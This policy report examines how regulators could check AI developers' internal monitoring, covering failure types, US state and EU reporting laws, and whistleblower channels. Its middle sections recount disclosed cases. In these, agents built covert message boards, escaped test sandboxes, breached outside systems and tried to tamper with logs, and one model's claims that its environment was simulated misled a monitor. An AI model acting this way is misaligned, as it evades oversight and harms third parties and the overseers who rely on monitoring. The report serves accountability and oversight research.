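# How regulators could verify AI developers' internal risk monitoring

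## What developers monitor, and what a regulator sees

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, watch for customers who misuse a model, incidents inside the company, and signs that a new model has acquired a dangerous capability, such as skill at designing biological weapons. Internal monitoring means that the developer itself records, flags, reviews and escalates these matters.

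Governments have started to regulate this monitoring, mainly by requiring developers to report on it. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and in Europe several large developers have signed a code of practice with similar duties. A regulator learns from these reports what the developer noticed and decided to send, but not whether the monitoring works. Someone outside the company has to check that. Possible methods include protecting employees who speak up, sampling the company's records, planting test cases and keeping logs that reveal tampering.

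### One event, from record to report

In a hypothetical case, a customer spends three evenings asking a chatbot for help with growing a dangerous bacterium, spreading the request over dozens of innocent-looking questions. The developer stores each session as a transcript of the inputs, the outputs and any actions the model took. A classifier, a program that scores text for one category of harm, runs over the transcript, perhaps alongside fixed rules such as a list of forbidden terms. A score above a set threshold raises an alert. An employee or a more capable model then reads the transcript and judges whether the alert is real. If it looks serious, the reviewer escalates it to a specialist team, which can close the account, tighten the classifier or call the police. Finally, someone, probably a lawyer, works out whether the company has to tell a regulator.

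Customer misuse goes through this process in large volumes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. A case usually ends when the account is closed, and a ban does not by itself create a duty to report. The developer also has the conversation but seldom learns what the customer did next.

To catch incidents inside the company, developers monitor their own staff and models. Employees increasingly hand work to agents, models that carry out tasks on company systems with little supervision. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automated checks on the use of its coding agent, checks on proposed changes to the company's code, security monitoring, and what staff notice in ordinary use. OpenAI uses a monitor built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review the tool use and internal reasoning of coding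 agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor does this within 30 minutes of the end of a session, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts the relevant teams. LLMBase, an AI news site, reported that about 1,000 conversations drew moderate-severity alerts over the monitoring period, and that OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams investigated further.

The internal case is harder to check from outside for two reasons. First, some of these agents can inspect the code and documentation behind the safeguards, and in some cases try to alter them, which no ordinary customer can do. Second, the developer may well hold the only record when an unreleased model misbehaves on its test machines, whereas misuse by a customer can leave traces with a victim, a bank or the police.

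In dangerous-capability tests, the developer's researchers produce the event themselves. They set the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, keep the transcripts, and compare the scores with thresholds the company set in advance. A score above a threshold serves as the alert. Debate follows about what the score means, including whether the test was hard enough and whether the model was really trying, and managers decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Outsiders usually get a summary. METR, an independent organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, got more than that when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February report. Even so, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes the report as relying substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs that AI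 was accelerating research.

### Five ways the monitoring can fail

An event can be lost at any stage before it reaches the regulator, and where it is lost matters a good deal. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | The monitoring never recorded or examined the activity | A research team runs a new model on machines that nobody connected to the logging system |
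| Missed detection | The monitoring recorded the activity but did not flag it | A customer asks about a toxin in coded terms, and the classifier scores the chat as chemistry homework |
| Dismissed alert | The monitoring flagged the activity, and a reviewer wrongly judged it harmless or nobody acted | A reviewer with 300 alerts waiting closes one about stolen passwords as a testing glitch |
| Withheld incident | The developer knew of an incident and did not report it as required | Managers agree in a meeting that an incident qualifies, then let the deadline pass |
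| Altered record | Someone falsified a record when making it, or changed or deleted it later | An engineer deletes a session log the week before an inspection |

A coverage gap and a missed detection look the same from the outside because neither produces an alert. They need different remedies, since a better classifier does nothing for traffic that never reaches it. Anthropic disclosed a coverage gap in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting on contractors' traffic switched off logging along with blocking. Whether a developer dismissed an alert or withheld an incident depends on what it knew and on the law, because an incident counts as withheld here only if some rule required a report.

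The usual measure of monitoring is its detection rate, the share of real cases that it flags. Suppose customers make 100 serious attempts at misuse in a year. The monitoring examines traffic containing 80 of them and flags 60, and reviewers confirm 45. The detection rate is 60 percent. A developer that looked only at the traffic it had examined would calculate a rate of 75 percent (60 out of 80). A regulator who knew only about the 45 confirmed cases could not calculate a rate.

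A monitor's detection rate is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the real cases, and those missing from the developer's own list are the ones that matter. LLMBase reports, for instance, that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported through formal channels, along with other worrying ones. This is encouraging, but the 100 percent detection rate covers only cases that employees noticed. An agent that hid its actions well enough could evade both the employees and the monitor.

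### Why the regulator cannot simply watch

The first obstacle to giving the state a live feed of everything the developer records is volume. In 2026 Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for models that had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. An official who spent one minute on each flagged transcript, working 1,800 hours a year, would finish in about 85 years. The regulator would therefore have to run its own classifiers, and would face the same uncertainty about its detection rate as the developer does.

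Privacy is a more basic objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their legal trouble, and businesses paste in contracts and source code. Standing government access to these conversations would be mass surveillance, whatever its purpose. Internal transcripts contain less of other people's private information but far more trade secrets, such as research methods and details of unreleased models.

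Giving a regulator access to a developer's monitoring also creates security risks. Each new login or connection is another route by which a thief could reach the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off for a company's own auditors, whose access to technical information such as logs, code and monitoring systems gives better assurance but raises the security risk. Access for an outside agency would presumably raise the risk further, because the agency has its own computers and staff turnover. A precise description of what the monitoring covers would also help anyone trying to get around it.

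Regulators also lack staff. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17. Money can fix a staff shortage, but not the conflict with privacy. All of these objections are much weaker against an auditor who reads a few hundred transcripts in a locked room than against a permanent feed of everything.

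### What the law provides today

California came first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

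A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits such risks, and must summarise its assessments whenever it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents.

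New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template but set shorter reporting deadlines. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains New York's reporting duties, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes those in Illinois. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, an alert from another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers of frontier models will operate in all three states.

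In Europe, developers can use the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) compares the Code's deadlines with California's.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Source |
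|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | AGORA |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with frameworks and outside audits from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | Morrison Foerster |
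| EU Code of Practice | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Kodama and Chen |

All three states also set a 24-hour deadline for telling the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Of the three states' reporting duties, only California's currently binds anyone. New York's registration portal opened on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large developers have until January 1 to register.

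The deadlines draw most of the attention, but the definition of an incident probably matters more. Under SB 53 a critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
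4. a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Illinois has the same list of reportable incidents. It doesn't cover the customer with the bacterium if the plot fails, or the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody is hurt, although a signatory of the EU Code would have to report that theft within five days. Deception by a model is the only incident that counts without actual harm, and the developer has to judge whether it raised the risk "materially". Most of what internal monitoring finds therefore never becomes reportable, even when the monitoring works perfectly.

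The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and Illinois uses that test alone. The reasonable-belief test makes it harder for a developer to leave an alert half-investigated and then claim it never "discovered" an incident.

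A California incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to include transcripts or logs. The EU Code requires more. Signatories must supply a root-cause analysis, the chain of events, and any patterns in their monitoring after release, with updates at least every four weeks while the matter stays open. The EU's AI Office can also ask for information and for access to evaluate models. SB 53 itself gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal that both developers and the public use to submit reports. The Office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

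Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. The public instead gets anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. In the documents they publish, developers may black out whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In California they must give the reason and keep the full text for five years.

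Developers have to disclose the least about models they use only internally. The duty to publish a risk summary starts when a developer makes a model available to third parties, so the only summary required for an internal model is the quarterly one. That summary covers "any assessment" the developer has made, so the state cannot use it to learn about risks the developer did not assess.

All of these duties apply only once the developer has recorded an event, flagged it and recognised what it was. If monitoring does not cover an event or fails to detect it, the developer has nothing to report and has broken no incident-reporting rule.

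### "Trust but verify"

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes roughly this complaint. It calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that "the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It adds that a company could comply by publishing a framework that promises to do almost nothing. A California Assembly analysis of the bill had also noted that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. New York requires somewhat more, since New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) obliges developers to describe their practices "in detail".

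Defenders of the law call its approach "trust but verify", a phrase they take from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned and Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar led. The case for starting with disclosure appears in Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers with Scott Singer as lead. It begins from a dilemma. If lawmakers act early, they may entrench rules that do not work; if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is a way out because it produces evidence for later and better rules, and because the companies hold most of the expertise anyway. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, reaches a similar view: mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that moves faster than detailed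 rules can follow. (Cuéllar, who also worked on the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and another of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.)

The two camps are closer than they sound, and their real disagreement is over how much can safely wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation was objecting to SB 53 as a model for a federal law, and it cites the same California report, which held that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers accept that California will have to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has gone further and will require annual outside audits from 2028.

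The case for disclosure first is fairly good for published frameworks and test results, because outside experts can read them, compare companies and point out what is missing. The case is much weaker for internal monitoring, because the evidence disclosed comes from the same monitoring system that is being assessed. SB 53's ban on false statements does not help much. It forbids materially false or misleading claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but exempts claims that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer whose classifiers miss half of what they should catch, and who has had no reason to suspect it, can therefore publish a confident account of its monitoring without breaking the law.

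## Failures of internal monitoring disclosed in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published detailed accounts of monitoring failures they had not noticed at the time. OpenAI staff saw warning signs for weeks before the company's models broke into another firm's systems. Anthropic discovered that its models had, months earlier, got into strangers' computers during tests. It also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for about 50,000 contractors.

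### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the models through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. It had left off the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability, but it had not intended them to attack anyone outside the test. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

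| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed, and what they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training leave messages for one another on a shared internal server and reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees both kinds of behaviour, which continue into June |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about network activity in the research environment | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
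| July 4–5 | The shared server fails under the agents' traffic, and another alert follows | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
| July 7–8 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
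| July 19 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its models to the breach | It tells Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |
| August 5 and 26 | OpenAI describes the earlier activity at a security conference, then publishes its full report | Outsiders learn that the signs went back to May |

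The June 27 alert is the clearest example of a dismissed alert in these cases. The security tool worked, and the responders traced the alert to the right evaluation and found the agents' improvised message board, but they let the run continue. The intrusion came two weeks later. ExploitGym has models attack software, so hostile-looking traffic from one of its runs presumably seemed normal. OpenAI's diagnosis is that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

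OpenAI also reports that on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board and what it meant, although one team had seen the messages in May and responders had seen them again in June. The company treated the July compromise as a security flaw in a server. It closed the weak points, told the server software's maker about the flaw and restarted the evaluations on July 7. By the next day the agents had a new message board. The delay also mattered because the model that led the intrusion was in training while the first message board was up, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the habit of using improvised channels.

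The intrusion occurred mostly in a coverage gap. OpenAI's monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, concentrated on coding agents and covered research runs much less. When OpenAI went back through the existing records, it found that models had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one training run. There was probably also a missed detection, because security tools were watching the research environment but OpenAI's chronology contains no alert between July 5 and July 19.

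By July 19, the agents had begun targeting OpenAI's own infrastructure. That day's alert was about this activity, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also writing rules on which behaviours require escalation and who can order a shutdown, and building tools to halt one type of evaluation everywhere at once.

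OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but it is a weak test because OpenAI knew by then exactly what behaviour to look for. The company had in any case received an alert two weeks before the breach. A different decision on June 27 would have helped more than a better monitor, so the 30-minute rule, which makes pausing the default, looks like the most valuable change on the list. Under that rule, a tired responder could still wrongly dismiss an alert as false.

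Outsiders can check only part of this account. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the events of July 7 to 13, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened in May, June and early July. OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that it withheld an incident, though. It went public a day after it connected its models to the breach, and SB 53 requires developers to report a break-in that injures nobody only in narrow circumstances. OpenAI reports that some models tried to tamper with the record of their own work, but that none of the attempts it observed reached the logs its monitors read.

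### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in the first week, the company found three separate exercises in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. A fourth incident turned up later.

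All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by one evaluation partner, Irregular. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open, and neither company knew.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed, and what they decided |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third-party systems | Nobody at Anthropic notices |
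| April | The earliest of the three incidents in the July report takes place | Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular notices |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins reviewing stored transcripts, two days after OpenAI's disclosure | It stops all cybersecurity evaluations the same day |
| July 24 | The review turns up three incidents | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the victims on July 27, though it cannot reach one of them |
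| July 30 | Anthropic publishes the three incidents | Outsiders learn of them about three months after the earliest |
| August | Anthropic assembles transcripts for METR and finds a set that its review had missed | It searches them and finds the January incident |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes the January incident and a new explanation of the others | Outsiders learn of it about eight months after it happened |

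Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its work on containing and monitoring internal agents had left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so closer monitoring would have had time to work. The incidents were also not especially hard to find, since Anthropic found three within a day once it searched the stored transcripts.

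Anthropic began its review only after a competitor's disclosure, and it is doubtful whether it would otherwise have looked. The company describes the review as proactive, which is fair with respect to the victims, since the two it reached had not detected anything. In a follow-up letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, makes a similar point about the April incident, arguing that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident, which the letter does not mention, strengthens this argument. Anthropic's monitoring missed it, and so did the first search, which overlooked the transcripts that contained it.

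Closing the coverage gap would not have guaranteed that every incident was caught. In its September assessment, Anthropic ran several monitors over the old transcripts to see which would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. A newer set of monitors that read the model's chain of thought afterwards missed only the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic considers that incident the most worrying, because the model made extensive efforts to publish malicious software that real computers then installed. Much of the evidence that the monitor relied on was written by Mythos 5 itself, which had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor accepted this and concluded that there was no real harm.

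Anthropic made a similar mistake. On July 30 it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the models had behaved more or less reasonably given what they had been told. It withdrew that interpretation six weeks later, after further experiments persuaded it that the models were biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and were reckless in pursuing their task. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. Anthropic had published its first explanation six days after finding the incidents, well within California's 15-day limit, but the explanation was wrong in a way that made its models look better. A rule that required a fast report but no later correction would have left regulators with the wrong explanation on file.

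In response, Anthropic built a classifier that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and to monitor runs as they happen. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent evaluations, it found other badly configured environments that models had made use of, though none of these cases had compromised outside systems.

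Anthropic also screens the tasks on which it trains models, because a model that can pass a task by cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. It disclosed that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated flags on faulty tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them, and in April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

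### Anthropic's contractor traffic

Anthropic's largest disclosed coverage gap was in traffic from outside vendors, whose workers it pays to chat with Claude and rate its answers for use in training. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, those classifiers did not run on any of this traffic. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its Risk Report of August 14, 2026. The details here come from The Next Web's account of that report.

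| Date | What happened | Who noticed, and what they decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A setting meant for internal use turns off the classifiers on contractor traffic, along with the logging of anything they would have flagged | Nobody notices |
| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes its first Risk Report while the gap is open | It does not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk |
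| April 2026 | The gap ends after eleven months | Anthropic later has a model search the stored conversations for misuse |
| August 14, 2026 | Anthropic discloses the gap in its second Risk Report | It corrects the risk rating it gave in February |

About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and Anthropic now thinks that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

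Losing the classifiers' logging damaged the monitoring more than losing their blocking. If the classifiers had only stopped blocking, they would still have logged flags, and a reviewer would probably have questioned why contractors kept getting answers about pathogens. With both switched off, the contractor platforms produced no alerts, whether or not anyone asked a dangerous question. Anthropic had kept the raw conversations, so it was able to have Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors had typed. Excluding its own teams' traffic and deliberate safety testing left 62 flagged transcripts. Staff read all of them and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

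Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The search is decent evidence for this, but it depends on Sonnet 5's detection rate, and a contractor who knew how to disguise a question might have evaded it. The argument from short conversations is weaker. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts that long, repeated use is more dangerous but thinks a single exchange could still help an attacker a great deal if they were stuck on just one step.

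Anthropic writes that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also revised its February assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low". The February report is an example of the confident but mistaken account that SB 53 permits. Anthropic had left an entire group of users out of its analysis, apparently in good faith.

The August report contains two smaller failures of the same kind. In one, an outsider told Anthropic in April that a few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access had been available for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which suggests that its response was much better than its detection.

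In the other failure, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the security blog ai.rud.is. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found the agents because they noticed the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was an honest mistake by the agent but cannot confirm this without a monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

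Coverage gaps therefore vary in how much a later investigator can recover. The developer had stored the transcripts from the evaluations and the contractor platforms but had not examined them, so a search months later could still find what was there. No one will ever know what happened on the cluster. All of the gaps lay outside the developer's main product, in research runs, a partner's test environment, vendors' platforms and one employee's unlogged account. An outsider who asked only about the monitoring of ordinary customers would have missed them all.

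### Cases the developers chose to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic selected these cases themselves, so the cases show that such failures happen, even at companies that spend heavily on safety, but they are almost no evidence of how often. Ranking developers by how many failures they admit would be a mistake, because a company that never searches its transcripts will have nothing to admit. Anthropic searched only after OpenAI had published. A developer that has disclosed no failures may have excellent monitoring or may not have looked. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's August report on its own safeguards.

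Developers also decide how much detail to give. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four milder kinds of misbehaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but it did not publicly name any of the organisations involved and kept the descriptions short, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but the lack of detail means that readers have to take Anthropic's word that the real-world impact was minimal.

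The August Risk Report fully redacts at least one incident. Before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it whether the draft omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web, the model wrote in its review that one fully redacted incident was among the most informative about alignment and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and published the report with the incident still redacted.

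*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, but relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a developer's own report can test the developer's reasoning but have little chance of finding an incident that the developer left out.

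thezvi considers the disclosures mildly good news if they make up a large share of Anthropic's serious failures, and bad news if they are only a small sample. Nobody outside the company can currently tell which is true.

Developers are also more likely to disclose some of the five failures than others. A developer can admit to a coverage gap or a missed detection with only some embarrassment, and it can present a dismissed alert as an honest misjudgement. Disclosing a withheld incident would mean admitting that it broke a reporting rule, and an altered record would be even harder to explain. Neither developer disclosed a withheld incident or an altered record, but this would be expected whether such failures were rare or common.

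## Whistleblower channels

A developer has little reason to admit that it withheld an incident or altered a record, but an employee who knows about it can report it without the company's consent. Whistleblower laws are meant to make this safe. They name the authorities that may receive reports, forbid employers from punishing the person who reports, and sometimes require companies to run their own reporting channels.

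### One disclosure, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in California is on call when a security tool raises an alert about a test run, much as happened at OpenAI on June 27. The engineer thinks the run should stop, but a senior colleague closes the alert and the run continues. The engineer knows when the alert came, what the logs contained and who made the decision. The state would not learn any of this from an incident report, because nothing reportable has happened yet.

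The engineer could first report inside the company. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to run a channel through which certain employees can report anonymously. To use it, the engineer must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The company must then update the engineer every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

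Anonymity is the weak point of these channels. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the act doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to find out who wrote a report. If only four people saw the alert, the company could easily guess. The act also doesn't specify what makes an internal process "reasonable", so a company could have the channel run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

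The engineer can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority without going through the company first, for instance by calling the state's whistleblower hotline. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate agency, and officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. LawAI considers the external channels' confidentiality guarantees inadequate. The act also doesn't expressly protect an employee who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

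Next, an official has to decide whether the report is credible, whether the agency has any power to act on it, and what to ask for. SB 53 sets no deadline for these decisions. LawAI says the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve a violation of the law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about these reports each year, but this information might not show what happened to any individual report.

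The EU's AI Office, which opened its own channel in November 2025, has a more definite procedure. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) says that the Office is to confirm receipt within seven working days, decide within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* also describes a secure inbox where people can answer follow-up questions anonymously. The inbox may be more useful than the deadlines, because a vague first message about a dismissed alert is of little use until an official can ask which run it was and on what date.

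If the company fires the engineer, the engineer must show in a California court that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. This shift in the burden of proof favours employees, who seldom have access to the emails in which managers discussed the dismissal. The court can also issue a temporary order against the company, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. An appeal does not suspend the order.

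LawAI puts California's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower at no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover legal fees. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the act does not explicitly provide for back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. LawAI thinks an employee could still win damages, and that retaliation suits would deter a large company more than the fine.

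### How the laws compare

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own section on whistleblowers, but amendments signed in March 2026 removed it, according to a law firm's alert, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). In Illinois and California, too, a general law operates alongside the AI act, and the combination matters more than either law alone. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* contains SB 315 as enacted. The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

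| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Belief required | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a violation of the act | Reasonable cause | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
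| California, general law | Any employee | A violation of law, including SB 53 | Reasonable cause | Any government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief | A supervisor or any public body, including Congress |
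| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | The same class as SB 53 | The same matters as SB 53 | Reasonable cause | The state's emergency management agency, plus the same recipients as SB 53 |
| Illinois, general law | Any employee | A violation of law, including SB 315; a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Good faith | Government agencies, supervisors, officers and board members |
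| EU, AI Act channel | People with a professional connection to the provider, including contractors and shareholders | A violation of the AI Act | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | The AI Office |
| US federal bill (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Reasonable belief | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a supervisor |

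New York dropped its AI-specific section, but its general whistleblower law is still broader than SB 53 in most respects. It covers contractors, and the danger does not have to be catastrophic. However, employees must try to alert a supervisor before going to a public body, unless, for example, the danger is imminent or they reasonably expect the company to destroy evidence. Employers also have an easier defence than under SB 53, because they only need to show that they acted on other grounds.

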